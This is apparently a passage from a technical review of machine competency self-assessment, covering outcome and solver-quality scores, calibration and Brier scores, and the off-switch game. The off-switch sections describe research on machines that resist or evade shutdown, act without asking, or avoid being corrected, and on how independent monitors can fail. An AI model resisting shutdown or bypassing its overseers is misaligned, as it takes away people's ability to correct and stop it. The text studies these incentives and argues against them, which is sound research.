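| Past experience | What earlier attempts show about this one | Thresholds for how much they should count | Proposals only |

The factors affect one another. If engineers give the supply vehicle a more detailed map, model validity should rise. But the planner then has more states to search, so solver quality may fall unless the planner also gets more computing time. If the supervisor adds a stop on the way to the outpost, the expected outcome gets worse, but model validity and solver quality stay the same.

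### Outcome assessment

Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to use V(s), the value a planner already calculates, as the measure of its expected outcome. V(s) is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the bad results are. It also combines successes and failures into one total. Its size is arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the value but not the machine's choices.

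They use a separate measure that compares the whole range of results with the standard. Let z be the result of a trip, with higher numbers better, let f(z) be how likely each result is, and let z₀ be the worst acceptable result. The formula first needs two averages:

UPM = ∫ (z − z₀) f(z) dz, over results above z₀,

LPM = ∫ (z₀ − z) f(z) dz, over results below z₀.

UPM, the upper partial moment, is the average amount by which results beat the standard, counting failures as zero. LPM, the lower partial moment, is the average shortfall, counting successes as zero. The score is

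I_O = (UPM^k − LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k),

where k sets how sharply the score changes near the middle, and Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the curve with k = 1. The machine estimates f(z) by simulating many trips. The score is 1 if every simulated trip beats the standard, −1 if every trip misses it, and 0 if the average gain and shortfall are equal.

Suppose 80 per cent of the supply vehicle's simulated trips arrive 10 minutes early and 20 per cent arrive 30 minutes late. UPM is 0.8 × 10, or 8 minutes, and LPM is 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes. The score is (8 − 6) / (8 + 6), or 0.14. This is barely above neutral, although the vehicle arrives on time on four trips out of five, because the late trips miss the deadline by three times as much as the early trips beat it.

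If the late trips were only one minute late, the chance of success would still be 80 per cent, but the score would be 0.95. If they were an hour late, the score would be −0.2. A vehicle that arrives 40 minutes early on one trip in five and one minute late on the other four scores 0.82, even though its chance of success is only 20 per cent.

Whether this score is more useful than a probability depends on what the supervisor needs. If the outpost can use the medicine whenever it comes and each minute helps, a score that counts minutes is reasonable. If the wounded will die unless the medicine arrives within the hour, a delivery that is 40 minutes early does not make up for another that is one minute late. For such cases, Israelsen and colleagues recommend a simpler version that replaces the two averages with the chances of success and failure. In the original example it gives 0.8 − 0.2, or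 0.6, which adds no information to the 80 per cent chance of success.

Another difficulty is that a captured vehicle has no arrival time. Israelsen and colleagues suggest giving it an arbitrarily large one. Suppose that out of 100 trips, one ends in capture, 19 are 30 minutes late and 80 are 10 minutes early. The score is 0.12 if the designers count capture as an hour late, and −0.19 if they count it as ten hours late. The supervisor needs to know which figure they chose, because the chance of capture is the same in both calculations.

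The formula also gives the same score, 0.99 against the one-hour standard, to the two vehicles compared earlier, whose predicted times are 58 minutes, give or take one, and 40 minutes, give or take ten. The second vehicle's margins, both early and late, are ten times as large as the first's, so their ratio is the same. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot tell closely spaced results from widely spaced ones. Their remedies include calculating it for a range of standards. With a limit of 57 minutes, the 40-minute vehicle scores 0.98 and the 58-minute vehicle scores −0.86, which shows how little time the 58-minute vehicle had to spare under the one-hour standard.

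For the doughnut truck, which lost 100 points per step and gained 1,000 for arriving, Israelsen and colleagues set the standard at zero points. The truck could meet it only by arriving within ten steps without capture. In 10,000 simulated trips on a typical network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than it arrived, and the score was below zero. Because value iteration had given the truck the best possible policy, the low score reflected the difficulty of the roads.

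Israelsen and colleagues then ran 1,000 trips on each of three networks. On the first, the truck could not reach its destination without meeting the gang, and the score was −1. On the second, which offered a few ways through, the score was higher but still negative. On the third, which had several escape routes, it was positive. As intended, the scores rose as the task became easier. But the researchers concede that, because of the penalty for each step, the scores mostly measured the truck's ability to arrive quickly rather than to evade the gang.

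### Solver quality

A low outcome score may mean that the roads are bad or that the planner has not found the good ones. Solver quality is meant to separate these causes by comparing the machine's own planner with a trusted one that has more time, memory or processing power. The trusted planner only has to be good enough to serve as a reference.

The trusted planner is usually too slow to run on the vehicle, so a second model, trained on practice tasks, predicts the planner's results from features such as the number of junctions. Israelsen and colleagues trained two neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks, one to predict the trusted planner's average reward and the other how much the reward varies.

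Call the average and standard deviation of the reward μ_c and σ_c for the vehicle's own planner, the candidate, and μ_t and σ_t for the trusted one. If both sets of rewards follow bell curves, the overlap between them gives a quantity called the Hellinger distance, H:

H² = 1 − √(2σ_c σ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²))).

H is 0 if the curves are identical and approaches 1 if they hardly overlap. It does not show which planner is better, or whether the difference is large compared with the rewards that such tasks usually bring. Two further steps add this:

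f = |μ_c − μ_t| / (r_H − r_L),

M = sign(μ_c − μ_t) × √f × H.

Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the practice tasks, and the sign is positive if the candidate does better on average. The score is then

I_S = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M)).

The score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means the two planners are about equally good, and a lower score means the vehicle's planner is worse.

This version corrects two apparent errors in the 2025 paper. The paper subtracts the averages in the opposite order, which would give the worse planner the higher score. Israelsen and colleagues had the order right in 2018. Both papers also divide M by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5. They describe the score as levelling off when M is near −1 or 1, but division would keep the score between 0.90 and 1.10 whenever M is between those values.

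Suppose the trusted planner averages 600 points on the road to the outpost and the supply vehicle's planner averages 500, both with a standard deviation of 100. If rewards in the practice tasks spanned 2,000 points, H is 0.34, f is 0.05 and M is −0.077, so the score is 0.81, which means the vehicle's planner is somewhat worse than the trusted one. If the practice rewards had spanned only 200 points, the same gap between the planners would have given a score of 0.46. The score therefore depends on which practice tasks the engineers chose, as well as on the two planners.

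The simulations described earlier, which varied how far ahead a planner looked, used this score. In another set, Israelsen and colleagues varied how reliably the truck moved in the direction it was steered. Their trusted planner looked eight moves ahead. A planner that looked three moves ahead scored slightly above the trusted one when the truck went the right way only a quarter of the time, and slightly below it when the truck did so three quarters of the time. A planner that looked only one move ahead was moderately worse than the trusted one in the first case and much worse in the second. Looking further ahead probably helps less when chance determines most of the moves.

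The designers also learned from these results that the trusted planner's rewards varied widely whenever the truck followed its steering commands less than 90 per cent of the time. Below about 65 per cent, changing one of the planner's main settings seemed to make little difference. A team that expected such conditions might do better with another kind of planner.

The assumption that rewards follow bell curves is a weak point. The truck either arrives or is caught, so its rewards form two separate clusters, and Israelsen and colleagues admit that a single curve can describe them poorly. Two planners with the same average and standard deviation would get the same score even if only one of them risked a rare disaster. The prediction of the trusted planner's results may also be wrong on a network unlike those in the practice set. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues suggested that the model should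 also report its own uncertainty, so that users would know where they could rely on it.

### Three factors without a full method

The formulas for outcome and solver quality assume that the task description is correct. The remaining factors concern whether it is correct, which is harder to express as a number.

*Model validity* is the closest to having a working method. If the supply vehicle logs where it went and what it met, standard statistical tests can measure how likely that log would be if the model were correct. The surprise index can serve the same purpose, and Nicholas Conlon and colleagues have combined a version of it with outcome assessment in robots that explore changing surroundings. But these tests cannot be used on the vehicle's first trip in a new area, because there is no log yet. There are also no good general tests for models that exist only as a simulator or a large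 neural network, which new machines increasingly use.

For *alignment with user intent*, Israelsen and colleagues distinguish correctness from coverage. Correctness is whether the machine's rewards rank results as the supervisor would. To measure it, researchers can build on methods that estimate a person's preferences from their choices, and compare those preferences with the machine's rewards. Coverage is whether the description includes everything that matters. If the supply vehicle's states don't record whether vials are broken, no adjustment of its rewards can make it protect the vials. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage, but they speculate that using language models to question users about their goals could help.

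*Past experience* would let a machine use what it and others have learned on similar tasks. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's model does not include this change, but another company's drivers may have found out about it. A machine that received their reports could lower its confidence before its designers updated the model. Israelsen and colleagues do not give a formula for weighting such reports.

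### A learning-based aircraft

*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025) applied outcome assessment to a simulated fixed-wing drone that learned its model from data, whereas people wrote the doughnut truck's model. The drone's wingspan was 2.6 metres, similar to that of the small drones that soldiers launch by hand. It had 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could, while saving its battery and staying off the ground.

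The researchers had the drone take random actions on 40,000 one-minute flights and used the results to train a neural network to predict the drone's next position, speed and battery level. In the test flights, the drone used this network to compare possible sequences of actions, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again a second later.

Its designers had adjusted its rewards until it flew well, so a minimum total reward would have meant little to an operator. The study therefore used a version of the score that works with any result people can put in order, such as the number of targets visited. Each result gets a rank z, with higher ranks better, and z₀ is the lowest acceptable rank:

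UPM = Σ (z − z₀ + 1) P(z), over ranks from z₀ upwards,

LPM = Σ (z₀ − z) P(z), over ranks below z₀.

P(z) is the share of simulated flights with that rank. The score is again (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM). The added 1 makes a flight that only just meets the standard count as a success.

The researchers simulated 25 flights in still air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The averages were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets.

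| Result | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The study labelled scores above 0.5 "very good" confidence, scores near zero "fair" and scores below −0.5 "very bad". Asked whether it could visit at least three targets, the drone would report very good confidence in still air and an even chance in wind. Asked about four targets, it would report very bad confidence in both conditions. It would report very good confidence in both that it could reach a target within 20 seconds, even though wind made the times much more variable. A supervisor who asked only about the first target would therefore have missed most of the wind's effect.

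These labels can lead a supervisor to assume more certainty than the simulations support. The drone would report very good confidence in finishing with at least 40 per cent of its battery in still air and very bad confidence in wind, which the study defines as high certainty of success and of failure. But if the battery levels roughly followed a bell curve with the averages and deviations above, the chance of success was about 70 per cent in still air and 29 per cent in wind.

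The scores also depend on how people group the results. If the supply vehicle's designers rank its arrivals by the minute, this formula gives a score of 0.19 for the trips that are 10 minutes early or 30 minutes late. If they use only two ranks, on time and late, it gives 0.6 for the same trips.

Twenty-five flights is a small sample, since a problem that occurs on one flight in twenty has a 28 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. The study also took the flights from the same simulator that had supplied the training data, so it shows that the score responds sensibly to wind, but not that it would predict the flights of a real drone. Simulating the flights took about 47 seconds, nearly as long as the mission, while calculating the score took about half a millisecond. That delay is acceptable before launch but a problem in the air, because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop to reassess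 its chances as a ground robot can.

The money came partly from the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. The same contract also supported the 2025 paper by Israelsen and colleagues. DARPA asked its research teams for measures of four qualities in a machine's self-assessment:

- coverage, or whether it includes everything that affects competence;
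- correctness, or whether it gets the effect of each influence right;
- fidelity, or whether it predicts the level of competence accurately;
- reliability, or whether the machine then keeps to the level it stated.

The programme applied these measures only to machines that did not use their self-assessments to improve their performance, which kept the accuracy of a self-assessment separate from any benefit the machine got from it.

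Most documented results from this line of work concern fidelity. Aastha Acharya and colleagues applied the success-or-failure version of the score to machines with learned models in several noisy simulated tasks, and Israelsen and colleagues report that the score's long-range forecasts matched the results well. Coverage has much less support. The aircraft study changed only the wind, so it could not show whether the score would respond to a damaged wing, a heavier load or an enemy who jams the drone's navigation.

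### One number or several

Israelsen and colleagues leave open how to combine the five factors. They mention reporting all five side by side, as they did with outcome and solver quality, or reporting only the worst. Cao and colleagues also note that nobody yet has a systematic way to find all the relevant factors and combine them.

A supervisor with eight vehicles has good reason to want a single number for each, because 40 scores are too many to compare while the vehicles wait. But averaging the factors would be a poor way to produce that number. Suppose the supply vehicle scores 0.9 on four factors and −0.9 on model validity because its map is years old. The average is an encouraging 0.54, but the other four scores mean little if the map is wrong.

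Using the worst score avoids this mistake but causes other problems. The two formulas use different scales, so someone must first convert their scores to a common scale. A vehicle on its first trip would always get a low score for past experience, which would hide any differences in its other scores. False alarms also become more frequent as the number of factors grows. If each of five factors has an independent 10 per cent chance of being low by mistake, at least one will be low by mistake on 41 per cent of trips.

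Combining the factors into a single number also removes information the supervisor needs to decide what to do next. An outcome score of −0.6 with a solver quality of 1 suggests that the roads are bad, so the supervisor should look for an aircraft or a later deadline. The same outcome score with a solver quality of 0.3 suggests that the planner needs more time. A poor planner makes the outcome score unreliable, but a poor outcome has no such effect on the solver score. A formula that treats the factors as equals omits this one-way dependence.

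The machine should therefore keep the factors separate, even if its display shows only the lowest one and its name. It should also store the simulated trips. The aircraft study found that nearly all the computing went into the simulations, so a machine that has stored its trips can calculate a new score at once. If the outpost radios that it can hold out for 90 minutes, the supply vehicle can recalculate its score from the same trips, counting those that were 30 minutes late as exactly on time. If it had stored only the score of 0.14, it would have to run the simulations again.

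## When a machine's self-confidence is appropriate

A vehicle can apply every formula correctly and still report a confidence figure that misleads its supervisor, or respond badly to an accurate one. Its self-confidence is appropriate only if it meets six conditions, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Each vehicle in the last column of the table below fails one condition and meets the other five.

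| Condition | What it requires | A vehicle that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Reported chances match how often trips succeed | Reports 95 per cent before trips that succeed 85 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent before trips that succeed 40 per cent of the time |
| Discrimination | Confidence is higher before trips that will succeed than before trips that will fail | Reports 70 per cent before every trip, although day trips succeed 90 per cent of the time and night trips 50 per cent |
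| Right competency standard | Confidence concerns the result people want | Reports accurate chances of arriving within 90 minutes, although the outpost needs the medicine within 60 |
| Awareness of the competency boundary | Confidence falls when conditions exceed what the machine can handle | Is accurate in all the weather its testers tried, but reports 90 per cent on its first day of snow, in which it cannot steer |
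| Prompt revision | Confidence changes soon after conditions do | Is accurate at the gate, but keeps the same figure for ten minutes after its camera fails |
| Suitable action | The machine proceeds, asks or stops as its confidence and the stakes warrant | Correctly reports 60 per cent and sets out anyway, although a failure would be four times as bad as a delivery is good |

### Calibration and discrimination

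Let S be the chance of success that a machine reports before a task, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The machine is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every figure s that it reports. Of all the trips before which it reports 70 per cent, 70 per cent must succeed. A single trip cannot settle the matter, because a vehicle that reports 70 per cent and then fails may have been right about its chances.

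Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a way to score weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the usual form of the Brier score is

B = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where n is the number of tasks, sᵢ is the figure reported before task i, and yᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the result. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's own version also adds the squared error in the chance of failure, so it runs from 0 to 2.

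The score rewards honesty because of how the squares work out. If the true chance of success is q and the machine reports s, its expected score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when s equals q. A vehicle with a 70 per cent chance has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70 per cent, 0.25 if it reports 90 per cent and 0.30 if it reports certainty. Brier thought that forecasters who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that they were fooling only themselves.

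A machine's confidence reports can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose a vehicle makes 50 trips by day, which succeed 90 per cent of the time, and 50 by night, which succeed 50 per cent of the time, so 70 of the 100 trips succeed. A vehicle that reports 70 per cent before every trip is perfectly calibrated, but its reports cannot help a supervisor decide which trips to make. Its Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.21. A vehicle that reports 90 per cent by day and 50 per cent by night is also calibrated, and it scores 0.17.

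Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show where the difference comes from. They divide the expected Brier score into three parts:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

C is the success rate among all tasks for which the machine reports the same figure, and Q is the chance of success given everything the machine can observe. The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures the loss from giving the same figure to tasks with different chances of success. The third is the uncertainty that remains when the machine uses all its information. For the vehicle that always reports 70 per cent, the parts are 0, 0.04 and 0.17.

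A vehicle can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it reports 60 per cent by day and 20 per cent by night, it ranks the trips correctly, but its score is 0.26, the worst of the three vehicles. It is easy to repair, because anyone with its record can replace 60 with 90 and 20 with 50. This repair, called recalibration, does not help the vehicle that always reports 70 per cent, because any rule that replaces 70 with another number will give that number before every trip. That vehicle needs information that differs between day and night, such as a reading from a light sensor. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) treats reducing this kind of loss as mainly a matter of choosing the features a model uses.

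Brier's forecasters made an error that recalibration could correct. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained more often when they gave rain a higher chance, but it rained only half the time when they put the chance at 80 per cent or more.

### When to proceed, ask or stop

Suppose a success is worth G, a failure costs L, and staying put is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of going is

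pG − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (G + L). If a success is worth 1 and a failure costs 4, the expected value is 5p − 4, so the vehicle should go only if its chance is above 80 per cent.

The same formula shows how much a wrong estimate loses. If a vehicle reports a 90 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 70 per cent, it will go, and the trip's expected value is 5 × 0.7 − 4, or −0.5. Staying put would have been worth 0, so the error loses the value of half a delivery. If the vehicle reports 70 per cent when the true chance is 90 per cent, it will stay and give up an expected value of 5 × 0.9 − 4, or 0.5. The two losses are equal only because 70 and 90 are equally far from the 80 per cent threshold. If a failure counted as a loss of 6 instead of 4, the threshold would be 86 per cent, and the overconfident vehicle would lose 1.1 while the underconfident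 one would lose 0.3. If a failure counted as a loss of 2, the threshold would be 67 per cent, and both vehicles would rightly go, so neither error would matter.

An error affects the decision only if it moves the report across the threshold. With the threshold at 80 per cent, reporting 50 per cent when the truth is 70 per cent does not change the decision, but reporting 90 per cent does. The Brier score penalises both errors equally because it in effect averages over many possible thresholds. If a machine's tasks have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and G and L add up to 1 in each, the average loss from reporting s when the truth is q is (s − q)²/2. The Brier score is therefore better suited to a machine that will do many kinds of task than to one whose tasks all have similar stakes.

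Discrimination makes a large difference at these stakes. The vehicle that always reports 70 per cent would stay at the gate all 100 times and deliver nothing, while the one that can tell day trips from night trips would make the 50 day trips, for an expected gain of 25. If a supervisor overrode the first vehicle and sent it every time, the expected result would be a loss of 50.

Asking the outpost is worthwhile when the expected gain from a better decision is greater than the loss from the delay. Suppose a vehicle reports a 70 per cent chance of success because the road ahead is equally likely to offer a 90 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance, and the outpost can say which. The vehicle would go only if the answer was 90 per cent, in which case going is worth 0.5. If the delay subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.15, which is better than staying put.

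The threshold can also change during the trip. Stopping at the gate is worth 0, but stopping halfway along the road may leave the vehicle exposed. If stopping there is worth −1, the vehicle should continue only if 5p − 4 is above −1, so its chance of success must be above 60 per cent. If its camera then fails and the chance falls to 50 per cent, continuing is worth −1.5. A vehicle that is slow to revise its estimate will carry on and lose half the value of a delivery compared with stopping. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. Accurate assessments at the gate are not evidence that the machine will assess its chance accurately on the road.

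### Conditions outside the record

A machine's record can test its calibration only in the conditions the record covers. *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (National Academies, 2023) reports on a workshop for the US Army. At the workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described conformal prediction, a method that attaches a guarantee to the predictions of almost any model. The method measures the size of the model's errors on examples it was not trained on, and uses those errors to set a range for the next example.

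Suppose the supply vehicle has predicted its arrival time on 100 past trips, and on 96 of them it was no more than 12 minutes late. If the next trip resembles the past ones, the chance that it will stay within that margin is at least 95 per cent. With a poorer planner, the margin would be wider, but the chance of staying within it would still be at least 95 per cent.

Roth pointed out two weaknesses in the method. The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of them could fall outside the range every time. If four of the vehicle's 100 trips were in heavy rain, they may be the four on which it was very late. Engineers can set a separate range for rain if they have enough rainy trips. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. On the first day of snow, the vehicle has no snowy trips to learn from, and the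 guarantee does not apply to the 12-minute range.

To be aware of its competency boundary, a vehicle must be able to detect when the present trip is unlike its past ones, and calibration on past trips does not provide this ability. Checks on the designers' assumptions can partly provide it. A vehicle that finds no similar trips in its record should not report the average of dissimilar trips as if it applied.

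### The circularity objection

A supply vehicle whose camera software mistakes ice for tarmac will plan a route across the ice. If it judges the route with the same software, it will also report high confidence in it. This suggests a general objection to machine self-confidence: a machine assesses itself with the same faculties it is assessing, so a faulty machine will assess its own faults inaccurately.

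More evidence does not necessarily make a machine's self-confidence appropriate. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article on AI safety, observes that a decision-making system revises its beliefs when it receives new evidence, then relies on the revised beliefs just as it relied on the old ones. Nothing in this procedure would lead the system to conclude that its way of revising beliefs is unsound.

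A machine cannot certify itself, but a self-check can still be useful because a fault in one part need not affect every other part. A vehicle's wheel sensors may detect slipping even when its camera software has wrongly identified the surface as tarmac. The check's usefulness depends on how many faults impair it as well as the driving. Suppose one vehicle in ten has a fault, and the check raises no false alarms and catches 90 per cent of the faults that leave it intact. If no fault affects the check, a vehicle that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. If half the faults also disable the check, the chance is about 6 per cent. If all of them do, the chance stays at 10 per cent, so passing the check provides no information.

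Engineers can reduce the overlap by adding an independent monitor. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe a Pentagon strategy in which a machine checks its behaviour against built-in constraints while it runs, adjusts to fit them and informs the operator. They acknowledge that the machine is then, in a sense, arguing for its own safety. But people choose the constraints, and a program that checks only the vehicle's speed and position can be short enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly argues for safeguards that work as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the rest of the machine's reasoning is not.

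However, a small module cannot judge whether a road is safe from ambush. A monitor that could would need many of the planner's own sensors, maps and assumptions, so the two would overlap again. Their estimates would also be hard to combine. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that the average of several calibrated estimates is generally not calibrated. Suppose the planner and the monitor both start from a 50 per cent chance of success, and independent evidence raises each estimate to 80 per cent. Together, the evidence supports 94 per cent, but the average is still 80. If both had relied on the same sensor report, 80 per cent would be correct, so the supervisor has to know what each estimate is based on.

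Outside testers can check a machine's self-confidence without relying on its own judgment, by comparing its report with what actually happens. But Lyons and colleagues quote a warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the growing size and unpredictability of the software would make exhaustive testing too expensive. They propose testing machines in a variety of scenarios instead. The main gap in this approach is rare events.

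Suppose a failure does 500 times as much harm as a success does good, so a vehicle should go only if its chance of success is above 99.8 per cent. A vehicle that estimates its chance at 99.9 per cent will go. If its true chance is 99 per cent, the expected value of each trip is 0.99 − 0.01 × 500, or about −4. Testing could miss this overconfidence, because the vehicle has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 test trips without a failure, and its error adds less than 0.0001 to its Brier score. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one trip in 10,000 fails, testers would need about 30,000 independent trips without a failure.

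Once records of past performance exist, they can cover more trips than any test programme. Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Army workshop that radar testers can draw on 80 years of gradual changes, tests and operators' experience, while AI has very little such history. She recommended that programmes store and share data on how their systems perform after deployment.

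Even a long record covers only the trips that vehicles made. If a supervisor sends only vehicles that report more than 80 per cent confidence, a vehicle whose report of 70 per cent is too low never makes the trip that would show the error. The record can therefore reveal overconfidence, through failed trips, but not underconfidence. To find underconfident vehicles, the supervisor has to send some that report lower confidence, preferably in exercises where a failure would do little damage.

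An enemy can quickly make a machine's past accuracy a poor guide to its future accuracy. Roth described an algorithm that keeps adjusting its prediction ranges as results come in. In the long run, its error rate approaches the chosen target whatever the results, even if an enemy picks them. But a new decoy may stop five vehicles before the ranges have widened enough to warn the sixth.

### The off-switch game

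A machine's confidence in its ability to reach a goal is different from its confidence that the goal is right. A vehicle may correctly estimate that it has a 95 per cent chance of reaching an outpost, but going is still a mistake if the unit there left an hour ago. Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two kinds of confidence. The news site ZME Science presented research on robots with off switches as a study of machines' confidence in their own abilities, in which a highly confident robot never let a person switch it off. The research actually concerned how sure a robot is that its action is good for the person it serves.

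Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering an action. The action's value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U and the robot does not, although the robot's aim is to produce as much value for the human as it can. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U;
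- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action only when it does her no harm. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is always at least as much as acting at once, which is worth E[U], or switching off, which is worth 0. It is strictly more than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if it assigns a high probability to the action being good.

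Suppose the supply vehicle is certain to arrive and estimates a 90 per cent chance that the unit at the outpost wants the delivery. A wanted delivery is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the unit has gone into hiding, in which case a delivery would expose it and be worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. Waiting for a supervisor who knows where the unit is and decides correctly is worth 0.9, because she prevents the harmful trip.

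If the vehicle has only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and a failed trip does neither good nor harm, both values halve and the advantage of waiting falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In this example, greater ability gives the vehicle more reason to leave its off switch alone, because a more capable vehicle does more damage when its goal is wrong.

A robot that is certain of the goal gains nothing from a human's judgement and loses whenever she errs, so waiting for her decision is optimal only if she never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

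*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. Waiting is worth the gain from good actions that the supervisor allows, minus the loss from bad actions that she allows by mistake. If she decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.77, and the vehicle that is certain to arrive should still wait. It should wait as long as her error rate is below 31 per cent. If the vehicle were 99 per cent sure that the outpost wanted the delivery, that limit would be about 4 per cent.

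Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers therefore cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. Its uncertainty about its goal must be calibrated to what it knows about people's wishes.

### Objections to the game

The basic result depends on the strong assumptions that the human and the robot want the same thing, asking has no downside, and the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the result is also limited because the robot learns about the goal only from the human's decision.

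Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a little human error can remove a machine's incentive to wait. In his example, a digital assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel, and estimates that the booking's value to its owner is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of the owner's answers are misleading, booking without asking is the better choice. Neth also notes that the proof requires the robot to maximise expected value and to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, which is computationally infeasible in many complex problems.

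A machine that has information the human lacks may have a good reason to act alone. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a machine with code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system, but not both. The machine knows which kind of code it has, and the human knows which version is running. Running old code on the old system is worth 3, and running new code on the new system is worth 5. New code crashes the old system, for a value of −5, while old code does little harm on the new system, for a value of −1. If all four combinations are equally likely and the machine always waits for the human to decide, the best possible average is 1. If it runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the average is 1.75.

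A full report to the human would do even better than letting the machine bypass her. If the machine told her which code it had, she could allow exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, she can make the final decision with no loss of value. Partial reports are less dependable, and in some cases a little communication makes the machine defer less.

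Arbital's longer-term objection is that a machine unsure of its goal might avoid being switched off, study people until it has learned what they want, and then pursue that goal without them. Its independence would do little harm if it had learned correctly. But its designers may have left the right goal out of the set of possible goals they gave it, in which case it could not learn that goal however long it studied people.

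Carey illustrates the same worry with a 10 per cent chance that a programming error, a reversed sign, has corrupted the machine's account of what people value. A machine with this error may do serious damage and ignore an instruction to shut down, because nothing it can learn from the instruction makes shutting down look better. The expected result is negative whatever the human does. When Carey made the machine obey the instruction automatically, the human had a strategy with an expected result of 0.9. Even then, a machine that foresaw the automatic stop could sometimes avoid situations in which the human was able to order it. *The Shutdown Problem* proves more broadly that machines meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and that more patient machines will give up more to do so.

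### Why ability gives no licence to resist

These objections are reasons to doubt that a machine's own reasoning will always lead it to accept a stop order, but they do not entitle a confident machine to refuse one. A supervisor may stop the supply vehicle because the outpost has moved or because refugees have filled the road, and a 99 per cent chance of arrival does not resolve either problem. She may also have noticed a fault in the vehicle, which may itself have caused the high estimate. If vehicles could ignore the switch when their confidence was above 95 per cent, supervisors would be unable to stop some of the vehicles that most needed stopping.

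*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown commands should have strict priority over all other tasks, so that no number of deliveries can outweigh one stop order. Deducting points for disobedience does not guarantee that priority, just as deducting points for harming civilians does not rule out harming them.

Even if a stop order has strict priority, the designers must decide whose orders count. An enemy may forge a stop order, so the vehicle has to check that the order is genuine, but its confidence in its driving is irrelevant to that check. The toddler in the car raises the same question, and the designers can settle it before the car leaves by giving the switch to a parent. They also have to decide in advance what stopping means, since a vehicle that receives the order while crossing a river should probably drive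 to the bank first.

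## How well language-model agents judge their own abilities

A language-model agent reads the task and the results so far, writes its next action as text or code, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. An army might use one as a planning assistant that recommends roads to the supervisor, or run a smaller one on the vehicle itself. The route planners described so far can calculate their confidence from simulated trips, but a language-model agent usually has no explicit model of the task from which to calculate its chances, so any estimate has to come from another method.

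### Getting an estimate from a language model

The simplest way to find out how confident a language-model agent is about a task is to ask it for its chance of success as a percentage. This works with any model and needs almost no extra computing, but the figure may only reflect how people write about such tasks.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to run it many times and count how often its answers agree. If 16 of 20 plans use the northern road, the agreement is 80 per cent. An agent can repeat the planning before departure, but not the delivery itself.

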